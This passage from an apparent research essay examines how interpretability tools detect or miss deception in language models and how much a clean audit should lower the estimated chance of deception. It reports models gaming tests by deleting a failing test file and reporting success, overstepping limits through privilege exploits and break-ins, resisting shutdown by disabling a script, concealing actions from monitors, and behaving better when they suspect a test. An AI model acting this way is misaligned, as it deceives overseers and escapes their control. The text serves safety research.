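The last row of the table comes from a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how they train one. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that each activation has to pass through a piece of text instead of a list of dictionary entries. They start with three copies of the model:

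1. The target model stays unchanged. The researchers run it on a large amount of text and save its activations.
2. The *activation verbalizer* receives one activation, h, and writes a description of it.
3. The *activation reconstructor* reads only that description and produces an activation, ĥ.

Training rewards the second and third copies for making ĥ as close as possible to h. The descriptions are useless at first but become more informative as the reconstruction improves.

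Nothing in this training directly rewards true descriptions. Suppose the target is processing a first-person story about clothes, and the verbalizer's description quotes the words "my blue coat", which aren't in the text. The invented quotation still improves the score if the reconstructor interprets it as a sign of a first-person story about clothes. Something like this may explain an error in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), where a description quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that doesn't contain it. That error can be caught by checking the text, but a false claim about the model's private reasoning is much harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them with other methods.

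The verbalizer can also omit concepts that contribute little to an activation, because leaving them out barely worsens the reconstruction. SAEs miss weak concepts for the same reason. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, so Anthropic considers it impractical to read every token of a long transcript with one, and a thought at an unread token would go unnoticed.

Anthropic tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been given a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. AI auditors with NLAs identified the motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent with other interpretability tools. Even with NLAs, the auditors missed the motivation in at least 85 per cent of attempts.

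NLAs were more useful for following up behaviour that researchers had already noticed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and NLA descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in the same audit, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their audit findings with independent methods.

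### Concealment behind an innocent comment

Anthropic used SAEs and a verbalizer to examine two cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview. In the first, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have. It designed the exploit to disable itself afterwards, and a comment in the code included an innocent reason for this, that it would keep later file comparisons clean. But as the model ran the cleanup commands, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer's output included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection".

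The second case began with the accidental search in the table. The model submitted the forbidden answer but widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. It had already revealed this in its written reasoning, which described a margin that would look "tight but not implausibly tight". The internal evidence added less than in the first case, where it helped to decide between two explanations of the same code.

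Anthropic concludes that these versions of the model knew they were being deceptive. The evidence supports this, but the researchers examined these transcripts after noticing the behaviour, so the results reveal little about how many cover-ups the tools would catch. They also don't show how often the same features are active during honest work. In one training episode, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. In another case, strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model refuse to continue, so such a feature may accompany restraint as well as wrongdoing.

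Anthropic also searched training transcripts for suspicious features without starting from known misbehaviour. It flagged a transcript if a feature's strongest activation was in the top 1 per cent of a reference set, then sorted the results and reviewed the most worrying groups. This found several real problems, including a model that looked for the criteria used to grade it. But a weakly active feature would not have triggered a review.

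A different training episode shows that one of these tools can miss what another picks up. The model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never wrote about being graded, but about 10 per cent of the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". The SAE showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader.

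Anthropic trusts the verbalizer and suspects that the SAE was too small to learn the feature. That is reasonable, but the instructions mentioned a reward for passing the tests, so the verbalizer might have been describing the prompt rather than the model's reasoning about it. With only the SAE, Anthropic could have reported that the model showed no sign of thinking about its grader. Anthropic didn't test whether thinking about the grader affected what the model did.

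Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the same model with different safeguards) reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. White-box analysis indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. The card's summary therefore uses internal evidence to support a claim that something is present, not that it is absent.

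### Suspecting a test without saying so

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspects that it is a test. To look for unspoken suspicion in Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied the verbalizer at the point just before each of the model's replies. The headline result is that the model privately considered this possibility in about 29 per cent of transcripts, but the figure depends heavily on what counts as a transcript:

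| Unit | Share with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| Single replies | 7.6%, mostly unspoken (another 9.4% were unclear) |
| Separate conversations | About 29%, unspoken |
| Full investigations, which can contain dozens of conversations | More than half |
| Single replies in real use inside Anthropic | About 0.3%, unspoken |

The figure for full investigations may be partly due to "debrief" conversations at the end, where testing comes up more openly. The low rate in real use suggests that the verbalizer doesn't flag everything as a test. But most of the tests had higher stakes than ordinary programming work, and Anthropic acknowledges that high-stakes real use might produce more false alarms.

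*Natural Language Autoencoders* gives similar results for other tests. Descriptions showed signs of test awareness on 26 per cent of problems in a popular programming benchmark and in 16 per cent of cases in a test for destructive actions, where Claude never mentioned it. The rate was below 1 per cent in real conversations.

Anthropic considers 29 per cent low enough to conclude, along with its other evidence, that it has a "reasonably comprehensive understanding" of how the model behaves in unusual situations. However, awareness was especially common in scenarios about shutdown, high-stakes autonomy and the discovery of wrongdoing, where a model with something to hide would most need to behave well. The lack of signs of awareness in the other 71 per cent is also a negative result, and nobody has measured how sensitive the verbalizer is to such awareness. Anthropic also built a probe for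 the same kind of awareness, and its scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's.

Anthropic tested whether awareness of being tested changed the behaviour of an early version of Mythos Preview. It subtracted directions associated with being tested or monitored from the model's activations. As a control, it subtracted directions for unrelated contrasts, such as whether a train was arriving or leaving. Suppressing test awareness moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly helping users with harmful requests. It had little effect on deception, with no transcript scoring above 4 out of 10.

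This is some of the best evidence in the card that the model wasn't hiding deceptive tendencies during tests. The intervention also made the model mention less often that it was being tested, so it affected something relevant. But the model could have stopped mentioning the test while still acting on the belief that it was being tested, and removing a few directions may leave other copies of that information in place.

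Test awareness seems to have more influence on later models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored the result from 1 to 10. 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, meaning that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 29 per cent, which counted awareness whether or not it affected behaviour. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report which way the choices changed, or by how much.

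In a small outside experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, an audit of Fable 5.2 that looks like an audit could greatly underestimate how often the model cheats.

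### The incidents of July to October

Several incidents in 2026 provided a way to check these claims. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in a test's set-up gave them internet access. In a fourth, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access. In all four, the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

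Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It says earlier system cards had described both problems, and the April card does. According to that card, early versions of Mythos Preview searched computer memory for passwords and other credentials, and in training the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 per cent of episodes. The card also describes motivated reasoning, such as the model's argument, before deleting the test file, that "removing a file is different" from modifying one.

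So these incidents don't show that Anthropic declared something absent and later found it. They are also weak evidence about hidden goals, because a model that breaks into a system to finish its assigned task may have no other aim. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists another report, from October, on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use.

The closest thing to a reversal involved a review done before Anthropic allowed widespread internal use of Mythos Preview. A team spent 24 hours on about a dozen kinds of test, including one that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The team found "no evidence of coherent misaligned goals" and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviours, such as the cover-ups, appeared only in later use. The team's finding may still be true, since Anthropic attributes those behaviours to a reckless pursuit of users' goals. But the review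 was meant to find out whether internal use was safe, and Anthropic later wrote that it hadn't been aware of the level of risk at the time.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the failure. Its automated auditor struggled to imitate very long working sessions, many of the worst behaviours were too rare to appear in a small sample, and the short deadline encouraged the team to look for blatant problems. White-box tools alone would not have solved this, because they can only read activations from situations the testers create.

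The incidents reduced Anthropic's confidence. In April, it rated the risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as "very low". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated it "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. The summary of the June card had already used "low", so the change in wording may have come earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and tentatively agreed that the risk was still low.

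OpenAI's most serious incident can't be used to test a white-box claim, because the published investigations contain no white-box evidence. In July, agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that neither OpenAI's report nor the report by METR, an outside evaluator, mentions activations or interpretability. METR relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of those it evaluated. METR also had no access to the main model involved.

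OpenAI now reads activations. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system whose first layer is activation probes, followed by AI reviewers and human responders. The system uses internal evidence to raise alarms, which is a more modest task than certifying that a model has no deceptive tendencies.

### When written reasoning reveals less

Most of Anthropic's claims of absence in April relied on transcripts, which include the model's written reasoning. Transcripts become weaker evidence as models learn to do more without writing it down, and Mythos Preview showed signs of this. In one test, it had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning. It succeeded about 4 to 5 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 3 per cent for Opus 4.6. When Opus 4.6 had more room to think, it wrote about the side task and the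 monitor caught it, whereas Mythos Preview kept its written reasoning on the main task.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities partly because models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators of the recent incidents also needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team used to focus on fully reverse-engineering networks, but now prioritises detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes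 as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems.

A monitor that reads only text can't detect reasoning that never becomes text, but that doesn't show that white-box tools can detect it reliably. Lindsey lists evaluating these tools as one of the team's urgent tasks, along with improving and deploying them.

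## What the reversals share and how much a clean audit should change belief

Researchers have revised findings about grammar, board games, stored facts and lies. Usually the network stayed the same, and the conclusion changed because researchers used new labels, new data or a corrected threshold. The last four rows of this table aren't clear reversals, because the later work covered a different model, a different claim or a disputed definition.

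| Claim | Direction of error | Cause | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probes show that a network has learned grammar | False presence | Probes could memorise words | Untrained networks and random labels |
| High scores show that an SAE has found the model's concepts | False presence | The tests were too easy | Random networks and SAEs with random parts |
| Othello-GPT's board has no simple linear form | False absence | Probes looked for "black" instead of "mine" | New labels |
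| Unlearning removed the knowledge | False absence | Tests only asked the model questions | A test for hidden knowledge |
| Chat training introduced many new concepts | False absence, in the base model | The crosscoder's sparsity penalty | Checking each entry against both models |
| Probes barely detect lies that training put there | False absence, in part | Narrow training examples | Larger probes and more varied examples |
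| A probe catches 96% of lies in a role-playing test | Sensitivity overstated | A threshold based on tokens instead of replies | Repeating the analysis |
| Small networks combine group members by multiplying matrices | Wrong mechanism | The evidence also fitted other accounts | Altered networks and attempted proofs |
| Successful edits confirm where a model stores a fact | Wrong location | Edits work in nearly every layer | Editing each fact in many layers |
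| GPT-2 hardly plans ahead, but Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes | None | Different models and measures | Tests on models of several sizes |
| The share of readable neurons rose from 1.7% to about 90% | Unclear | Models, tools and definitions all changed | Nobody has yet separated these causes |
| Patching can find directions that a model doesn't use | Disputed | No agreed definition of a true explanation | Still open |
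| Claude Mythos Preview has no coherent hidden goals | None shown | Its later reckless actions served users' goals | Not tested by the incidents |

Researchers caught two more misleading negative results before anyone drew the wrong conclusion from them. Removing GPT-2's name mover heads did little damage because other heads took over their role, and SAEs trained on web text lacked a good feature for refusal even though the model itself represented refusal.

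### Controls for false alarms and for misses

Both false presences came to light when someone tried the method where there was nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends making such tests routine, for example by randomising a network's weights or shuffling the labels. They take little compute, because many need no retraining and 20 randomised versions are enough for a basic significance test. The probability that the real network gives a stronger result than all 20 by luck is at most 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent.

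But testing a method on a network with nothing to find can only reveal false alarms. Researchers discovered the misses by searching again with a different method, which people usually do only if they already doubt the first result. To measure misses in advance, researchers need models in which they have planted something for the method to find.

*The Dead Salmons* also describes four ways in which a finding can go wrong, and each of them has occurred in these cases:

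- The result varies with random choices. Two SAEs that differed only in their starting weights shared just 30 per cent of their features.
- Every explanation that the researchers allow fits badly. Linear probes for black and white misread at least a fifth of Othello squares.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as they did for the group networks.
- The measurement doesn't match the claim. A probe's accuracy shows what someone can decode, but researchers treated it as evidence of what the model uses.

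The linear colour probe's failure on Othello was a reason to try another kind of explanation before concluding anything about the network. More data would not have helped, because it reduces only the effect of random variation.

When several explanations fit a result, the cause is often the choice of test inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine Spanish form for "the doctor". If every doctor in the test data is a man, the neuron could be responding to doctors or to men. Only the first explanation suggests that the model assumes doctors are male. An auditor who preferred the second could report that the model had no such bias, and nothing in the test data would contradict the report. Adding sentences about male nurses and female doctors would help distinguish the two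 explanations.

### Why the reversals give no error rate

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) lists five disappointments, including saliency maps, SAEs and a study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. In that study, it took months of intensive work to find a group of components involved in one task, and the components did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that no finding has held up over time. But they chose the examples to make that argument, so the list can't show how often findings fail. Some findings have held up, such as the general method language models use to pick the right name in the sentences about Mary and John.

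The table above has the same limitation, since a finding appears in it only if it was prominent enough for someone to recheck and the recheck made a difference. Suppose researchers publish 200 claims, and others recheck the 20 that look most doubtful and overturn 12. The error rate among the rechecked claims is 60 per cent, but among all 200 it could be anywhere from 6 per cent, if the other 180 are right, to 96 per cent, if they are all wrong.

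Wrong reports of absence may also go uncorrected for longer than wrong reports of presence. When researchers announce a new feature or circuit, others try to use it and notice if it doesn't work. A report that there was nothing to find gives them less to build on, so they have fewer chances to discover the mistake. To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to choose published claims at random, including negative results, and repeat the work.

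### How a clean audit changes a probability

For a single audit, the calculation doesn't need an error rate for the whole field. It needs the method's sensitivity (s), its specificity (c) and the probability that the model was deceptive before anyone looked (p). Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 are deceptive, so p is 10 per cent. If s is 47 per cent, the audit misses 53 of the deceptive models. If c is 90 per cent, it correctly reports nothing for 810 of the 900 honest ones. That makes 863 clean audits, and 53 of those models, or 6.1 per cent, are deceptive. In general,

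P(deceptive, given a clean audit) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c].

The 10 per cent and the 90 per cent are both assumptions, and nobody knows what share of released models are deceptive. The 47 per cent is close to the success rate that Sheshadri and colleagues measured for white-box tools in the one AuditBench group where those tools clearly helped. That rate is only a loose guide to an audit's sensitivity, because the agent had ten guesses.

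Other sensitivities give very different results, with p and c unchanged:

| Sensitivity | Deceptive models missed, out of 100 | Honest models cleared, out of 900 | Probability of deception after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| 47% | 53 | 810 | 6.1% |
| 90% | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |

If the audit has a sensitivity of 10 per cent, a clean result should not change our belief about whether a model is deceptive, because the audit flags deceptive and honest models equally often. If the sensitivity is 47 per cent, more than half of the original suspicion should remain after a clean result.

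The same formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds after a clean audit = odds before × (1 − s)/c.

For a sensitivity of 47 per cent, the last term is 0.53/0.9, or about 0.59. A prior probability of 1 per cent should then fall to 0.6 per cent, and one of 50 per cent should fall to 37 per cent, so two people who disagreed strongly before such an audit will still disagree strongly afterwards, even if both accept the result.

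False alarms also affect how much a clean audit should change belief. If specificity were only 50 per cent, a clean audit with a sensitivity of 47 per cent would slightly raise the probability of deception, from 10 to 10.5 per cent, because honest models would pass less often than deceptive ones. Something similar happened in the first phase of the sandbagging game, when the only model the blue team cleared was a sandbagger.

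### When the method may be blind to the target

A sensitivity measured on planted models may not apply to the deception that worries auditors most. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers have no examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They discuss a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not detect.

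The model may have planned to mislead the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but say someone would have to investigate. Until someone does, testing a deception detector on this model would not show whether the detector works.

Suppose, then, that there is a 30 per cent chance that a method can't detect strategic deception at all, and that otherwise it detects every case. The probability that it misses a deceptive model is 30 per cent. With the same 10 per cent prior and 90 per cent specificity, the probability of deception after a clean audit is

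0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.03/0.84, or about 3.6 per cent.

This calculation assumes that a blind method never flags a deceptive model by accident. If it did so 10 per cent of the time, the answer would be 3.2 per cent. Without such accidental flags, but with a sensitivity of 90 per cent when the method works, the answer would be 4.4 per cent instead of the 1.2 per cent in the table.

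More tests on the same kind of planted model can't reduce this doubt, because they don't show whether success on those models carries over to real deception. For a clean audit to lower the probability of deception from 10 per cent to below 1 per cent, the auditors would need to be at least 92 per cent sure that the method can detect real deception at all, even if a method that can detect it never misses a case.

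### Several tools with one blind spot

Auditors can use several tools in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether they fail together. If ten safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all ten will fail at once in 1 case out of 10 billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, they will fail together 10 per cent of the time, and nine of the ten add nothing. The paper compares ways to make AI systems safe and leaves out evaluations, but the same arithmetic applies to audits.

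Take the method with a 30 per cent chance of being blind, and add another tool with the same chance. If the two were independent, only 9 of the 100 deceptive models would be expected to pass both. But suppose both tools depend on the same assumption, so that either both work or neither does. Then the expected number is still 30. Each tool also wrongly flags a tenth of honest models, and if those errors are independent, 729 of the 900 pass both:

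| Second tool | Deceptive models that pass both | Honest models that pass both | Probability of deception after two clean results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 30% chance of blindness, but independent | 9 | 729 | 1.2% |
| Same blind spot as the first | 30 | 729 | 4.0% |
| Catches only half of deceptive models, independently | 15 | 729 | 2.0% |

Adding a second tool with the same blind spot makes a clean result slightly less reassuring, because the second tool catches no deceptive models that the first missed and wrongly flags some honest ones. A much weaker tool is a better addition if its errors are independent of the first tool's. Dung and Mai likewise argue that research should often favour a less reliable technique over a more reliable one if its failures have less in common with those of existing methods.

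White-box tools such as probes, steering and SAEs usually rely on directions in the activations, so all three could miss deception that no stable direction encodes. White-box and black-box tools can also share test inputs, as they would if auditors examined the Bird Labs model only as free users.

AuditBench gives some evidence that different tools can miss different things. Giving the agent conversation summaries from Petri, another auditing program, lowered its overall success rate to 30.9 per cent. With the summaries, the agent found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone, but its successes on an animal-welfare behaviour fell from 60 runs to 37. Auditors who ran both versions separately would do better across these two behaviours than those who ran only the version with the higher overall success rate.

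### How many planted models a low miss rate requires

A developer might want to claim that its audit method misses fewer than 1 per cent of deceptive models. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of detecting the deception in all of n models with planted deception would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. A team that detects it in all 299 models can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. If the team misses one, it needs 473 models in total to make the same claim.

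No set of planted models described so far is close to that size. Even if an agent found the behaviour in all 56 AuditBench models, the miss rate could be as high as 5.2 per cent at the same level of confidence. That figure treats the 56 models as independent, although they contain only 14 different behaviours. If each behaviour is counted once, the miss rate could be as high as 19 per cent even with a perfect score. Auditing the same model many times doesn't solve this, because repeated runs measure how reliably an agent finds one behaviour and provide little evidence about behaviours that nobody planted.

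### What researchers expect from interpretability

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) describes once expecting white-box methods to provide highly reliable safeguards, because faking internal computations should be harder for a deceptive model than faking answers. Nanda now objects that this argument holds black-box methods to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Nanda says interpretability's basic limitations include errors in its tools, the lack of known right answers, and the difficulty of proving that deception is absent.

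Nanda doubts that either approach can provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and suggests a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. Nanda would instead use interpretability as one layer among several, alongside methods such as reading a model's written reasoning and setting traps for it. It would mainly contribute evidence whose errors differ from those of the other methods, like the weaker but independent tool in the table above. Nanda is less sure that the forecast holds if large numbers of AI systems start doing the research.

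Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, has built a research programme on similar views. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends starting from a practical problem, choosing a *proxy task* that gives measurable feedback, and trying the simplest methods first. It regrets having spent much of 2024 judging SAEs by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, because those scores didn't show what SAEs were good for. The team also says it was disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, its own and other people's.

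In one of the team's main examples, a white-box method showed that a negative result was wrong. Anthropic's alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model was recognising the tests and choosing the most ethical action. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. In another example, a simple method was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, and its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. It always complied once the prompt said that shutdown took priority.

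The programme is better suited to explaining an action that someone has noticed than to certifying that a model has no hidden goals. Success on a proxy task also may not carry over to the problem it stands in for. The team warns that a lie detector might catch only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", and so score very well on an easy benchmark while missing strategic deception.

Potts (2025) defends the field more broadly in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. The paper argues that networks are closed systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. It also credits interpretability with improvements to models, such as better designs inspired by the discovery of induction heads. But Potts concedes that interpretability had no safety success story in August 2025. When an update made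 GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. Potts thinks someone whose livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks should rely mainly on adversarial behavioural testing for now, while investing in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. The later Sonnet 4.5 result is a good candidate for the missing success story, because behavioural testing had begun to fail.

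Hendrycks and Hiscott expect much less from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's parts. They argue that researchers can't compress a model with terabytes of weights into an explanation a person can grasp without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a serious problem for negative results, because an explanation can cover nearly everything a model does and still omit the rare situation in which it deceives. They recommend planning on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability won't work out. Their criticism doesn't extend to all white-box work, since they support methods that find and adjust broader patterns in the activations, but those methods also need measured miss rates.

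*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* goes further, arguing that it is probably better to do without interpretability for almost any purpose, especially countering deception. AuditBench offers some support, since its best tools were all black-box. But the Sonnet 4.5 result shows that the claim is too strong as a general rule.

### What a negative report should state

Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. "We found no deceptive representation" isn't falsifiable unless the auditors say what would have counted as one and where they looked. Even carefully designed audits may not require this for a negative result. In the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues required the blue team to support every accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility, but they set no such requirement for clearing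 a model.

A report of absence should cover at least six things:

| Item | What the auditors should state |
|---|---|
| Target | The behaviour or representation they looked for, and what would have counted as finding it |
| Tools | Each method, its settings and its threshold, and whether they chose the threshold beforehand |
| Layers | The layers and tokens they examined, and the inputs they used |
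| Known positives | The planted or natural cases on which they tested the same procedure, and how those differ from the target |
| Miss rate | The share of known positives they missed, with a confidence interval, and the false-alarm rate on clean models |
| Access | Whether they had the weights, training data and earlier versions of the model, and how much time and computing power they had |

Because of the tool-to-agent gap, the known positives should go through the whole procedure, including the step where a person or an AI agent interprets the output.

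Audits need to describe access in some detail because "full access" can mean many things and doesn't guarantee a good search. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to detect lies told by four language models, and varied how many layers, examples and parameters each detector had. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, but access to more was not. On unseen kinds of lie, more access sometimes didn't help, while larger detectors still did better. A better-designed detector might have made better use of the extra layers.

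Goyal and colleagues also describe the limits on the only outside investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. If such an investigation had found no sign of a problem, readers would need to know these limits to judge how much to trust the finding.

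An adequate negative report needn't be long. This one is invented:

> We looked for signs that the model knowingly gives users false information. We applied linear probes and an SAE to layers 20, 30 and 40, at every token of 5,000 replies to free and business users, and nothing exceeded the thresholds we had set in advance. The same procedure flagged 41 of 60 models trained to lie in this way and 6 of 60 clean ones. We have not tested the procedure on lying that arose in ordinary training. We had the model's weights, but not its training data or any earlier version.

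The miss rate in this report is 19 out of 60, or 32 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 20 to 45 per cent. A reader who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the model lies in this way could lower that to 3.8 per cent after a clean audit. Across the confidence interval, that figure ranges from 2.4 to 5.3 per cent, and the reader would still have to add some doubt about whether the procedure works on lies that nobody planted.
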